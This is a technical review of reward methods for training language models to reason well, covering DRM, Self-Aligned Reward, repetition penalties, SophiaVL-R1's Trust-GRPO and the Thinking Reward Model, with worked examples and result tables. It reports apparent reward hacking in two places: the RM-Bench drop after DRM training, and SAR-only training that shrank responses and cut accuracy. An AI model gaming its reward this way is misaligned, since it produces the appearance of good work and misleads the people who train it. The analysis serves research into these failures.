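On average, DRM alone did no better than the answer-based reward for the two Llama-based models and about a point better for Qwen3-8B. With DRM alone, Llama gained less than 1 point over the untrained model, compared with almost 5 from preference training on the same kind of question. The answer-based reward achieved little too. Qwen3-8B already got about 85% of these questions right, so many groups of 16 traces would have had identical rewards, leaving it nothing to learn from. DRM rarely has that problem because it gives different traces different scores. The paper's most useful practical result is that using both rewards gave the best average for all three models.

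The most worrying result is the fall on RM-Bench, where Qwen3-8B lost 12.6 points and R1-Distill-Llama-8B lost 6.6. RM-Bench tests whether a model can pick the better of two responses, as the training questions do, so it should have been one of the easiest places to improve. The attached answer may be part of the reason. If the judge sees the correct answer in place of the model's own, a vague comparison that would suit either verdict could score well, and training would put less pressure on the model to get its own verdict right. This explanation is a guess, but the pattern looks like reward hacking. The main text reports only eight of the 19 test sets for these runs, and RM-Bench isn't one of them.

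### Length and flawed reasoning

Reward models often give longer responses higher scores, so a model trained with these rewards may simply learn to write more. Wang, Su and colleagues report neither the lengths of the reasoning traces nor an experiment that holds length constant. Averaging the log-probabilities of the reasoning keeps long traces from getting lower confidence scores just because they are long, but padding with predictable text can then raise the score.

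Their choice of reward model does reduce the risk. Wang, Zeng and colleagues tested how often their reward models preferred a concise good response to a bad one. The multilingual model preferred the good response 84.7% of the time when the bad one was also concise, and 78.3% when it was long. For a version trained on English data, the rate fell from 84.6% to 59.8%. Length therefore biases the multilingual model much less, though it still has some effect.

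It may also be less reliable on long reasoning. The responses in its training data averaged 1,157 characters, less than a page, and were finished replies to users rather than reasoning traces with false starts and corrections. According to Featherless AI, which hosts the reward model, it handles conversations of up to 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words), while the DRM experiments allowed outputs of about 8,000 tokens.

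No human rated any of the traces. The evidence that DRM selects better reasoning, and not just more correct answers, comes from GPT-4o. Wang, Su and colleagues asked it to identify traces that had correct answers but flawed reasoning, and it found far fewer in the training sets chosen by DRM than in the answer-based ones. The prompt told GPT-4o that each answer had been verified as correct, the kind of information that led judges to overlook errors in Yeadon and colleagues' physics study. GPT-4o may therefore have missed flaws in both sets, though this wouldn't obviously favour DRM.

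The paper's one worked example is also less convincing than it should be. A user asks for the home address of a woman in New Zealand. One response refuses, and the other supplies an address. The randomly chosen trace raises privacy concerns but at one point rates the response with the address slightly better, before settling on the refusal. The trace DRM selected is clearer and more decisive. Wang, Su and colleagues credit it with identifying the privacy risk, but its main argument is that the address is probably invented, an objection that might not apply to the woman's real address.

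GPT-4o's count also covers only the traces chosen for training. The team didn't repeat it on traces the models wrote after training, so we know that the models' answers improved but not whether their reasoning did.

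## Self-Aligned Reward: scoring focus on the question and absence of repetition

DRM relies on two other models to score relevance and coherence. *Self-Aligned Reward* (Han, Krishnan and colleagues, ICLR 2026) uses only the probabilities that the model being trained gives to its own words. Its score, SAR, compares how predictable a response is with and without the user's question. The paper proposes SAR as an addition to an answer check, not a replacement for one.

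### How the score works

SAR is based on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 1 means the model was certain of every word. A perplexity of 4 means it was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. SAR calculates the perplexity of a response twice:

ppl(a) = exp(−(1/|a|) × Σ log P(aⱼ | a₁ … aⱼ₋₁))

ppl(a | q) = exp(−(1/|a|) × Σ log P(aⱼ | q, a₁ … aⱼ₋₁))

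SAR = (ppl(a) − ppl(a | q)) ÷ ppl(a), cut off at −1 and 1

Here q is the question, a is the whole response including its reasoning, |a| is its length in tokens, and aⱼ is its j-th token. Here are two possible responses to the pencil problem, with invented perplexities:

| Response | Without the question | With the question | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3 × 8 = 24 pencils bought. 2 × 5 = 10 given away. 24 − 10 = 14." | 6.0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
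| "Let's read the problem carefully and solve it one step at a time." | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.10 |

The first response is hard to predict without knowing about Maya's pencils. The second could begin an answer to almost any maths problem, so knowing the question hardly helps to predict it.

The formula can also be written in terms of single words:

SAR = 1 − exp(−average of v), where v = log(P(word with the question) ÷ P(word without it))

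Han and colleagues illustrate this with a problem about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. "Janet" and "16" get high values of v when they first appear, because only the question makes them likely. The second "Janet" is easy to predict from the first, so its v is low. SAR uses the average of v, so every low-value word reduces the score. If the first pencil response repeated its sums, and the question made none of the repeated words more likely, the average would halve and SAR would fall from 0.75 to 0.5.

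But v measures how much the question helps predict a word, not how much the word contributes to the solution. Once 24 and 10 have appeared in the response, "24 − 10 = 14" is easy to predict without the question, so the step that produces the answer scores very low. The misread trace would probably score about as well as the sound one, because it also takes its numbers from the question. A response that only copied out the question should score very well.

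### What SAR adds to the answer check

In the main experiments, a response receives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus 0.2 × SAR. A correct response therefore gets at least 0.8 and a wrong one at most 0.2, so SAR affects the ranking only among correct responses and among wrong ones. SAR also lets the model learn from groups in which every answer is correct or every answer is wrong.

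To see what SAR favours, the team used GPT-4o to sort Qwen3-1.7B's responses to 200 maths questions into four types, and added two artificial types that state an answer without reasoning. They report each type's advantage with SAR at full weight. Their version of GRPO subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so subtracting the answer check's contribution (+0.5 or −0.5) from the advantage leaves SAR's contribution.

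| Type of response | Average length | Advantage | SAR's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and concise | 144 | 1.15 | +0.65 |
| Correct but redundant | 236 | 1.00 | +0.50 |
| Partly correct, wrong answer | 457 | −0.01 | +0.49 |
| Completely wrong or irrelevant | 406 | −1.44 | −0.94 |
| Correct answer, no reasoning | 5 | −0.04 | −0.54 |
| Wrong answer, no reasoning | 5 | −0.68 | −0.18 |

SAR gives clearly lower scores to responses that have little to do with the question. It distinguishes concise from redundant responses only slightly, and it scores partly correct responses with wrong answers as highly as correct but redundant ones. Among responses that contain only an answer, it scores the wrong ones higher.

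### Accuracy and length

Han and colleagues trained four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on maths problems and tested them on five maths benchmarks, ranging from GSM8K to four decades of AIME problems. They compared SAR with the answer check alone and with two length penalties. O1-pruner penalizes responses longer than their group's average, and Efficient Reasoner compares lengths only among correct responses. The table shows average accuracy in per cent and, in brackets, average length in tokens.

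| | Untrained | Answer check (GRPO) | With O1-pruner | With Efficient Reasoner | With SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 41.5 (825) | 53.4 (763) | 52.6 (572) | 52.1 (667) | 54.1 (602) |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.0 (765) | 69.1 (1,031) | 67.8 (609) | 67.4 (579) | 71.4 (894) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 35.2 (850) | 45.9 (448) | 40.6 (393) | 40.8 (375) | 46.2 (368) |
| Gemma3-1B | 22.6 (1,097) | 31.8 (1,866) | 31.2 (1,530) | 31.3 (1,237) | 32.2 (1,017) |

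SAR gives the best accuracy for all four models. Compared with GRPO, it improves accuracy by 0.3 to 2.3 percentage points and shortens responses by 13% to 45%. On these figures, the paper's claim of at least 4% better accuracy and 30% shorter responses than GRPO doesn't hold for every model. With PPO, an older training algorithm, SAR shortened the responses of all four models but improved the accuracy of only two.

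The more convincing result is that SAR shortened responses without the loss of accuracy that came with both length penalties. The penalties sometimes shortened them more. Qwen3-4B used 579 tokens with Efficient Reasoner and 894 with SAR, but was 4 points more accurate with SAR.

Results outside this setting are mixed. On two logic benchmarks, the maths-trained models mostly did a little better with SAR, but Phi-3.5-mini's scores fell from 67.6% to 57.4% on one and from 98.2% to 90.8% on the other. For two vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, adding SAR slightly lowered average accuracy on the maths benchmarks.

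### Training without the answer check

Han and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on SAR alone. Its average accuracy fell from 53.0% before training to 21.0%, and its average response shrank from 765 tokens to 84. Even on grade-school problems, accuracy fell from 76.2% to 39.7%.

This looks like reward hacking. A short response full of details from the question scores well whether or not it solves the problem. Han and colleagues conclude that checking the answer is still critical, and they are surely right about this score.

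A milder version of the same problem may occur even with the answer check in place. Training normally includes a penalty that stops a model from drifting too far from its starting point. When the team removed this penalty, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy with SAR fell from 54.1% to 53.3% and its responses became shorter, while accuracy with the answer check alone rose from 53.4% to 54.0%. The differences are small enough to be noise, but they are consistent with SAR favouring brevity at the expense of accuracy.

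*VIG* (2026) uses a similar idea for questions about images, rewarding reasoning that depends on the image and not just on the preceding text. It also keeps an answer-based reward.

### Counting repeated word pairs

A cruder way to discourage repetition is to count repeated word sequences. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarded Multimodal Coherent Reasoning Across Diverse Visual Domains*, do this for models that reason about images, using pairs of neighbouring words:

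non-redundancy = 1 − (repeated word pairs ÷ all word pairs)

Take the sums from the pencil problem, "3 × 8 = 24. 2 × 5 = 10. 24 − 10 = 14", and treat each number or symbol as a word. If a pair counts as repeated each time it appears after the first, the scores are:

| Trace | Repeated pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The sums alone | 0 of 14 | 1.00 |
| The sums, then "3 × 8 = 24" again | 4 of 19 | 0.79 |
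| The sums, then "8 × 3 = 24" | 1 of 19 | 0.95 |
| The lucky trace's sums (3 × 8 = 26), then "3 × 8 = 24" | 3 of 19 | 0.84 |

The recheck that exposes the lucky trace's error draws almost as large a penalty as the idle repeat. Reversing the order of the multiplication avoids most of the penalty, so a model could keep repeating itself as long as it varied the wording. ROSCOE's repetition score, which compares meanings, would be harder to evade this way.

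The full reward combines this penalty with four other signals. Two compare the reasoning with the model's own final answer, one in meaning and one in wording. Another matches the things the reasoning mentions with objects in the image, and the last uses an entailment model to check whether each step follows from the one before. Zhang and colleagues trained two sizes of the model Qwen2.5-VL on this reward and measured average accuracy on six benchmarks. They then left out some of the signals:

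| Reward | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 70.7 | 74.8 |
| All five signals | 74.6 | 81.4 |
| Without the repetition penalty | 73.5 | 80.2 |
| Without image matching | 72.0 | 78.5 |
| Without the step check | 71.8 | 78.1 |
| Only image matching and the step check | 74.0 | 80.7 |

Removing the repetition penalty lowers the score by a little over a point. Oddly, removing it together with both comparisons with the answer lowers the score by only 0.6 or 0.7 points. Those comparisons may encourage the model to keep restating its answer, and the penalty may be useful mainly for limiting this. The difference could also be noise. Some of the paper's numbers are also unreliable, since the untrained 7-billion-parameter model scores 82.2 on the MME benchmark in one table and 89.5 in another.

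Correct answers may have influenced this method, although Zhang and colleagues call it label-free. Each signal's weight depends on its estimated reliability, and one way to estimate that is to correlate the signal with accuracy on a small set of questions with known answers. Zhang and colleagues call this calibration optional and offer alternatives, such as equal weights, but they don't specify in their experimental setup which option they used. They also write that "without reference answers" the method uses only three of the five signals, which is puzzling because the formulas for the other two don't use reference answers.

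Unlike SAR, this reward made the reasoning longer. The training curves include a rising "length reward" that isn't one of the five signals, and Zhang and colleagues take the extra length as a sign of better reasoning. In blind comparisons, GPT-4o rated the trained 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning above the untrained model's about 91% of the time. This comparison does test reasoning written after training, but it didn't control for length, and GPT-4o may simply have favored the longer traces.

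### When a recheck is redundant

Once a trace is finished, nearly every recheck looks redundant, because removing it would change nothing else in the trace. Suppose that 5% of a model's calculations are wrong and a recheck catches four errors out of five. Out of 100 rechecks, 96 change nothing, and an editor could delete them all. But a model that never rechecked would leave four more errors uncorrected per 100 calculations. Whether a recheck is worth writing depends on how likely an error was beforehand, which is hard to tell from the text alone.

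Most rechecks in current models seem to change nothing. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that reflection mostly confirms the model's existing conclusion and adds little accuracy, although traces that contain it are still useful as training data. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) also found that rechecks rarely reveal errors, and recommends concentrating them where errors are likely. This may be partly because the checks are shallow. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), prompting models to reflect more fully fixed 69.3% of the cases where they had failed to correct themselves.

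The same paper tests directly whether a step is needed by replacing it with an incompatible one and letting the model continue from there. If the model still reaches the correct result, the step was probably dispensable. On ten questions, many of the original steps were dispensable by this test. This is a much better test of utility than counting repeated words, but it requires many reruns and a known correct answer.

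Recent training rewards also use the answer key to avoid rewarding brevity when the answer is wrong. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a judge model grades verification and efficiency separately, so a trace can earn credit for checking its answer even if it loses some for dead ends. When training a model to be concise, the method rewards a short response only if its answer is correct. *CLUE* (2026) gives credit for each new inference that the evidence supports and none for restating one. It also gives extra credit for brevity only when the answer is correct.

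SAR also includes the answer check, which seems to protect useful rechecks. According to GPT-4o's labels, Qwen3-1.7B checked its work in 47% of AIME responses after training with SAR, compared with 42% after training on the answer check alone. On the MATH benchmark, both figures were 29%. These percentages count responses with at least one check, so the model may still have made fewer checks per response.

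### How much to spell out

People can also disagree about whether a step that repeats nothing is too obvious to need saying. Lee and Hockenmaier say that the truism "A part of something is present in that something" is marked as necessary in one dataset and unnecessary in another. Both datasets draw on WorldTree V2, a collection of school science explanations.

The first dataset comes from *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021). Dalvi and colleagues told their annotators to include everything a young child would need to know to answer the question, so it makes sense that obvious steps counted as necessary. The second comes from *ThoughtSource* (Ott, Hebenstreit and colleagues, 2023), and its evidence for a disagreement is weaker than Lee and Hockenmaier suggest. *ThoughtSource* includes an example from the dataset about how sperm cells differ from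 egg cells, and the human-written explanation contains this very sentence.

The example is still useful because it also includes an AI model's explanation, which gives the correct answer and notes that sperm cells have a tail and egg cells don't, without the truism. Most adults would find this complete, but a young child might not. Redundancy therefore depends on the reader, so a task-agnostic score has to be based on an assumption about who the reader is.

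### Questions with a false premise

Focus is hardest to score when the question contains a mistake. Suppose a user asks which antibiotic will cure their flu fastest. A good response explains that a virus causes flu and that antibiotics don't work on viruses. A response that recommends an antibiotic is worse, but it sticks more closely to the question as asked.

SAR's treatment of the good response would depend on what the model already expects. Suppose it has written "Antibiotics will" and the next word is "not". If the question leads the model to expect a recommendation, "not" might have a probability of 0.02 with the question and 0.10 without it. Then v is log 0.2, or about −1.6, and the word lowers the score. Han and colleagues interpret negative values as a sign of possible irrelevance or redundancy, but here the word is the most important one in the response. A model that already knows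 the premise is false would find "not" likely and give it a positive value. SAR would therefore encourage corrections mainly in models that already tend to make them. (The response as a whole could still score well, since it would mention flu and antibiotics.)

*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) suggests another way to measure focus. A model reads only the response and reconstructs the most plausible instruction behind it, which can be compared with the real one. From the good response about flu, the model would probably reconstruct something like "Do antibiotics work against flu?", which isn't what the user asked.

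The good response could also fail on groundedness, because it contradicts the question's premise.

A better definition of focus is addressing what the user needs, which here is to recover from flu. But then a judge has to know that antibiotics don't work on viruses, so scoring focus requires knowledge of the subject. A judge without that knowledge could mark the correction down as a digression and give full marks to the response that recommends an antibiotic.

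## SophiaVL-R1 and the Thinking Reward Model: separating quality from correctness

SophiaVL-R1 and the Thinking Reward Model, like SAR, pair a quality score with an answer check, but their quality scores come from graders trained to judge a whole trace. SophiaVL-R1 gives the quality score less weight when traces with wrong answers score higher than those with right ones. The Thinking Reward Model learns only from traces with correct answers, and its score is ignored in training when the answer is wrong.

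### SophiaVL-R1's grader

SophiaVL-R1 is a 7-billion-parameter model that reasons about images and text. In *SophiaVL-R1*, Fan, Feng and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop rewarding flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer. In one example, the task was to find y in a parallelogram from the options 3, 6, 10 and 13. The reasoning trace set up the wrong equation, got y = 22.33, noted that no option was close, and then picked 6 as the closest. Because 6 is correct, an answer check gives this trace full marks. The paper's grader gave it 0.2, and gave 0.9 to a trace that correctly set the opposite sides equal.

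To build the grader, Fan and colleagues first collected responses that a 7-billion-parameter model had written during ordinary GRPO training. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, then graded each response on five criteria:

- Logical soundness: each step follows from the one before.
- Correct reasoning: the methods and facts are right and properly applied.
- Error identification: the trace has no logical flaws, unsupported assumptions or incorrect steps.
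- Language consistency: the trace doesn't switch between languages.
- Redundancy: the trace avoids repetition and irrelevant steps.

The first three criteria are hard to tell apart, and all mostly concern validity. The judge gives one number between 0 and 1 with no explanation, so nobody can tell which criterion determined the score. Its prompt omits the correct answer and includes an instruction to grade the process rather than the result.

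This produced 470,331 graded responses. Fan and colleagues filtered out noisy ones, balanced the rest so high and low scores were about equally common, and trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the remaining 156,703. This model grades responses during SophiaVL-R1's training.

The Thinking Reward Model makes some bad mistakes. In one group of responses to an open-ended question, it gave 0.8 to a response that covered six of the key points and 0.0 to one that covered eight. On VLRewardBench, which tests whether a judge picks the better of two responses, it was right 48.6% of the time overall and 54.4% on reasoning questions, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o-mini scored lower overall (41.5%) but higher on reasoning (58.2%). The paper doesn't compare the reward model's scores with human ratings.

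### How Trust-GRPO discounts the score

Fan and colleagues expected the grader to be unreliable, and designed a version of GRPO, called Trust-GRPO, that checks it against the answer key. The model writes eight responses to each question. Trust-GRPO averages the quality scores of the responses with right answers, does the same for those with wrong answers, and calculates a trust weight for the whole group:

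trust weight = 1, if the right answers have the higher average or the averages are equal

trust weight = exp(average for right answers − average for wrong answers), otherwise

reward = answer reward + 0.3 × trust weight × exp(−step ÷ total steps) × quality score

The second exponential is the annealing schedule. It shrinks the quality score's influence over the run, from full strength to about 37%.

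Suppose the three pencil traces form a group at the start of training. The grader gives the sound trace 0.9 and the lucky trace 0.3, but it overlooks the word "each" and gives the misread trace 0.9 too. The average is 0.6 for right answers and 0.9 for wrong ones, so the trust weight is exp(−0.3), or 0.74. (One of the paper's own examples, about splitting a restaurant bill, also comes to 0.74.)

| | Sound | Lucky | Misread |
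|---|---|---|---|
| Answer reward | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Quality score | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Reward without the trust weight | 1.27 | 1.09 | 0.27 |
| Reward with the trust weight | 1.20 | 1.07 | 0.20 |
| Advantage, answer check only | +0.71 | +0.71 | −1.41 |
| Advantage without the trust weight | +0.90 | +0.49 | −1.39 |
| Advantage with the trust weight | +0.85 | +0.55 | −1.40 |

The misread trace stays far behind in every version because the quality score can add at most 0.3. The trust weight multiplies every quality score in the group by the same number, so it can't change the order of the traces either. Here it narrows the gap between the sound trace and the lucky one from 0.41 to 0.30, even though the quality score was meant to create that gap.

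The grader's trust weight also falls partly because it correctly gave the lucky trace a low mark, which brought down the average for right answers. If it had also overrated that trace, giving it 0.9, the two averages would have been equal and the trust weight would have been 1. The weight therefore measures how well the scores agree with the answer key, so a grader that penalizes lucky answers will sometimes get a lower weight than one that doesn't.

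Another problem arises when all eight answers are right or all are wrong. One of the two averages then has nothing in it, so the trust weight is undefined. Its value wouldn't matter anyway, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any factor applied to every quality score, including the 0.3 and the annealing. The quality score alone therefore determines the advantages, at full strength. On a question the model always gets wrong, training reinforces whichever wrong response the grader scores highest. This might help if that response was nearly right, but it could also teach the model to make mistakes that the grader misses.

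### What happens without the safeguards

The table shows accuracy on MathVista (mathematics with images) and MMMU (university-level questions from many subjects), and average accuracy across these and four other benchmarks. The averages are calculated from the published results and leave out a seventh benchmark, MME, which uses a different scale.

| Training | MathVista | MMMU | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
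| None | 67.5 | 58.7 | 67.4 |
| Answer check only | 69.9 | 58.0 | 68.2 |
| With the quality score, no safeguards | 67.4 | 56.7 | 67.4 |
| With the quality score and annealing | 70.2 | 60.0 | 69.1 |
| With the quality score, annealing and trust weight | 71.3 | 61.3 | 70.3 |
| The same, but with an untrained grader | 68.4 | 57.0 | 68.5 |

Adding the quality score without safeguards eliminated the average gain from training and gave worse results than the answer check alone on five of the seven benchmarks. With both safeguards, adding the quality score improved results by about 2 points over the answer check alone, but only with a trained grader.

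Both safeguards can only reduce the influence of the quality score, so a weight of 0.3 may have been too high. Fan and colleagues didn't test a smaller fixed weight, which might have worked as well as the more elaborate scheme.

SophiaVL-R1 also tested another way of measuring trust, scoring each response three times and reducing the weight if the scores varied. Accuracy on MathVista was 69.1%, lower than with annealing and no trust weight. A grader that makes the same mistake every time will look perfectly trustworthy by this measure, but a comparison with the answer key can expose the mistake.

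These results measure only the finished model's answers. Nobody graded its reasoning, and at least one of the paper's examples isn't encouraging. Redundancy is one of the five criteria, yet when asked which of two pictures an AI had made, SophiaVL-R1 wrote three times that the one on the right looked more modern.

### Why the Thinking Reward Model uses only correct traces

Trust-GRPO corrects for a grader's mistakes during training. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to keep correctness out of the score from the start. They had a judge model, DeepSeek-V3.2, compare pairs of traces for the same question, then trained a scorer, the Thinking Reward Model (TRM), on the judge's preferences.

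In early trials, some traces had wrong answers, which made the judge's choices inconsistent. For example, it isn't obvious whether the misread pencil trace, with its single slip, is better or worse than the lucky one. Zhang and colleagues found that correctness could overshadow the quality of the reasoning, so they kept only traces with correct answers. The sound and lucky traces could still form a pair, but the misread trace would be left out.

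This is a sensible solution, but it needs an answer key for every question in the training set. It also excludes traces with wrong answers from TRM's training data, so TRM's scores for such traces are extrapolations.

The judge compares traces on four dimensions:

| | Efficiency | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Global ("macro") | No needless branches, restarts or repeated checks | The argument stays on the problem, and changes of direction make sense |
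| Local ("micro") | No filler or restated results within steps | Steps are correct, justified and consistent with each other |

In the terms used so far, both kinds of efficiency mostly mean avoiding redundancy. Global effectiveness combines focus with loose coherence, and local effectiveness is mainly validity. Because validity is one of the criteria, the score isn't completely separate from correctness. A scorer that has learned to detect bad arithmetic in traces with right answers should also detect it in traces with wrong ones.

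### Turning a trace into a graph

Zhang and colleagues convert each trace into a directed acyclic graph to make the detours in a long trace visible. In this kind of diagram, arrows run from each step to the later steps that build on it and never form a loop.

They first split the text into steps at blank lines, then join fragments, using opening words that tend to mark a new step, such as "so" and "but", as a guide. DeepSeek-V3.2 then goes through the steps in order and classifies each one as continuing from the previous step, returning to an earlier one, or combining several branches. To keep the prompt short, they include only the current path and the ends of the other branches. A program then merges each unbroken run of steps into a single block.

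In one of the paper's examples, a trace finds the derivative of x³eˣ from the definition of a derivative. It sets up and evaluates a limit, rechecks one of the terms, and then confirms the result with the product rule. In the graph, the two checks are side branches that rejoin the main line at the final answer.

The judge scores the global dimensions from one-sentence summaries of all the blocks, each labelled with its block's position in the graph. It scores the local dimensions from the full text of the blocks that lead to the final answer, without the side branches. A mistake in an abandoned branch therefore doesn't count against the validity of the steps, which avoids one of the problems that Lee and Hockenmaier found with existing metrics. The summaries are riskier because a language model writes them and could hide a gap in the argument.

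In a final prompt, the judge receives its four verdicts and both full traces and gives an overall preference. The order of the traces can sway judge models, so Zhang and colleagues ran the comparisons in both orders and kept only consistent preferences. This produced about 103,000 pairs for training and 1,500 for validation, at a total cost of around $5,000.

TRM itself is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that reads the plain text of a trace, with no graph, and outputs one number. Training adjusts it to predict the judge's preferences:

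probability that A is better than B = sigmoid(score of A − score of B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−x))

If A scores 2 points more than B, the predicted probability that A is better is 0.88.

The traces came from seven models in three families with different styles. For instance, GPT-OSS traces are often terse notes, while Qwen3's tend to be conversational. If many of the pairs mixed families, TRM could have partly learned to recognize the family the judge preferred.

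### How well the labels hold up

Zhang and colleagues report that TRM agreed with the label from the judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, on 88.6% of the held-out pairs, while two process reward models agreed on 62.5% and 46.3%. These figures measure how often each model matches DeepSeek-V3.2's labels, not whether those labels are correct.

DeepSeek-V3.2 was 78.6% accurate when it read the raw traces instead of the graphs, but this counts 232 ties among the 1,497 pairs as errors. Without the ties, its accuracy was 93%. If a coin toss had settled each tie, the expected accuracy would have been about 86%, so most of TRM's 10-point lead comes from never producing a tie. Zhang and colleagues see the ties as a weakness of judging raw text, because the graph shows differences that are otherwise hard to see. Some ties may also occur because the two traces are equally good.

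To check that the labels didn't just reflect DeepSeek's biases, the team asked three human experts and three other language models to compare 400 of the pairs. The humans agreed with the labels 90.0% of the time, and the models between 86.3% and 93.0%, with ties excluded.

For a choice between two traces, 90% is high (a kappa of about 0.8 if the labels are balanced). It's far higher than the 50% in *Long Listening Thoughts*, where students also compared traces that had reached the same correct answer. But those students weren't allowed to call a tie. The experts were, and the paper doesn't give the number of ties. This matters a lot:

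| Ties among the 400 pairs | Labels the experts endorsed | Share of all 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 360 | 90% |
| 60 (about DeepSeek's rate on raw traces) | 306 | 77% |
| 160 | 216 | 54% |

The pipeline had also removed most of the close calls before the experts saw any pairs. It made about 130,000 comparisons and kept about 104,500, dropping roughly a fifth, presumably because the judge called a tie or gave inconsistent verdicts. The 90% therefore applies to pairs that both the judge and the experts found clear.

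During training, one model's traces for the same question are often much alike. TRM still gives them different scores, and those differences affect what the model learns. It's unknown whether people would agree with TRM's scores for such similar traces, because both the labels and the human check leave them out. The study also doesn't report how often the three experts agreed with each other.

### Is it choosing better traces or shorter ones?

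TRM improved accuracy when used for best-of-N selection. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024 (AIME24), Qwen3-8B solved 44.7% with one trace each. When it generated 16 traces per problem and TRM selected one, it solved 64.0%, or about six more problems. TRM's input was only the reasoning, not the final response, and it had never been trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. Larger models gained less. On AIME25, GPT-OSS-120B went from 80.0% to 86.7%, and Qwen3-235B from 71.3% to 78.7%.

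Zhang and colleagues conclude that better reasoning leads to better outcomes. A simpler possibility is that TRM picks short traces. Two of its four dimensions reward efficiency, and in both of the paper's scored examples, the shorter trace scored higher and the longer one lost marks largely for checking its work.

Choosing short traces is a surprisingly good strategy in competition maths. Dinardi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Virtues of Brevity*, had three models write five solutions to each of 400 AIME problems, and compared simple ways of picking one:

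| | Average of single attempts | Shortest | Longest | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.0 | 89.0 | 78.2 | 89.2 |
| Grok-3-mini | 81.0 | 85.2 | 74.9 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.5 | 92.5 | 85.5 | 93.0 |

Picking the shortest solution takes no judgement, yet it was almost as good as taking the most common answer. It helped less with programming problems and slightly hurt Grok-3-mini. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found average gains of 2.2 to 15.7 points on maths benchmarks from choosing the shortest trace over a random one, and *OpenThoughts* (2025) found that the shortest response beat the longest for most models on AIME24. Shorter solutions probably do better because models keep writing when they are stuck. *ShorterBetter* (2025) looked at problems that two small models solved only some of the time, and found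 that the wrong responses were on average more than 5,000 tokens longer than the right ones.

Zhang and colleagues compared TRM with two process reward models, but not with choosing the shortest trace or taking a majority vote. Without these baselines, we can't tell how much of the 19-point gain required judging quality.

The starting point of 44.7% is also oddly low. *TrajSelector* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran the same model on the same 30 problems, also with 16 traces each. Picking a trace at random solved 19 problems (63%), majority voting solved 20, and various process reward models solved between 17 and 20. So TRM's selection raised Qwen3-8B to about the accuracy that random selection achieved in *TrajSelector*.

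A tight length limit might explain this. Zhang and colleagues cut traces off at 8,192 tokens when they built their training set, but they don't give a limit for the selection test. If they used the same one, many of the longer traces would have stopped before reaching an answer, and any preference for short traces would have helped a lot. This is speculation, but it would be easy to check.

There is also evidence that structure matters apart from length. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) turned traces from ten reasoning models into graphs, much as Zhang and colleagues did. For the same question, shorter traces were more often correct, but the share of steps in abandoned branches predicted correctness better. When they sampled 64 traces for each AIME 2025 problem and picked the one with the smallest share of abandoned steps, accuracy rose by roughly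 5 to 13 points over a random choice, generally more than when they picked the shortest.

Feng and colleagues also tested the cause more directly. They took wrong traces by DeepSeek-R1, cut each off after its first failed branch, and let the model continue. It reached the right answer 20.9% of the time, compared with 29.4% when the failed branch was removed. The failed attempts seem to have hurt the model's reasoning even after it had abandoned them. If so, TRM's preference for traces with few dead ends could reflect a real effect on accuracy, and length would be partly a symptom of dead ends.

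Short traces aren't always good, either. *Select2Reason* (2025) recommends the longest traces as *training* examples because they contain more reflection and backtracking. But that study compared traces for different questions, and a trace may be long only because its question is hard. TRM still needs to be tested by comparing traces of similar length.

### Gating the reward

Zhang and colleagues also used TRM in GRPO training, together with an answer check. Their reward is:

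r = r_v × (1 − a + a × sigmoid(r_t))

r_v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, r_t is the TRM's quality score, and a sets how much r_t counts. SophiaVL-R1 used a = 0.2. The table shows three traces with invented scores, and what would happen if a were 0.8.

| | Good, correct | Poor, correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| r_v | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| r_t | 2 | −2 | 3 |
| sigmoid(r_t) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.95 |
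| Reward, a = 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Advantage, a = 0.2 | +0.88 | +0.52 | −1.40 |
| Reward, a = 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Advantage, a = 0.8 | +1.34 | −0.28 | −1.06 |

The wrong trace gets no reward, even though TRM scores it highest. SophiaVL-R1's formula adds the two rewards, so it would still have given this trace some credit. Multiplying them prevents this, and it also means that the model learns nothing from a group of wrong answers. Multiplication suits a scorer trained only on correct traces.

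Both correct traces have a positive advantage when a = 0.2, but when a = 0.8 the one with poor reasoning has a negative advantage, so training would make a correct solution less likely. This may be why larger weights did worse. The results below are average accuracies for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five science and general reasoning benchmarks and on five maths benchmarks.

| Weight on quality (a) | Science and general reasoning | Maths |
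|---|---|---|
| 0 (answer check only) | 27.9 | 44.0 |
| 0.2 | 31.1 | 46.1 |
| 0.5 | 30.0 | 45.7 |
| 0.8 | 28.1 | 43.8 |

At a weight of 0.8, the improvement over the answer check almost disappears. Both this study and SophiaVL-R1 therefore found that a quality score helped in small amounts but lost its benefit in large ones. Zhang and colleagues didn't test any weights between 0 and 0.2, so the best value could be even lower.

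Even with a small weight, TRM can have a large influence. When every answer in a group is correct, the differences between rewards come entirely from TRM's scores, and the weight a cancels out just as the 0.3 does in Trust-GRPO. Such groups will become more common as the model improves, and their traces may be the close calls on which nobody has tested TRM.

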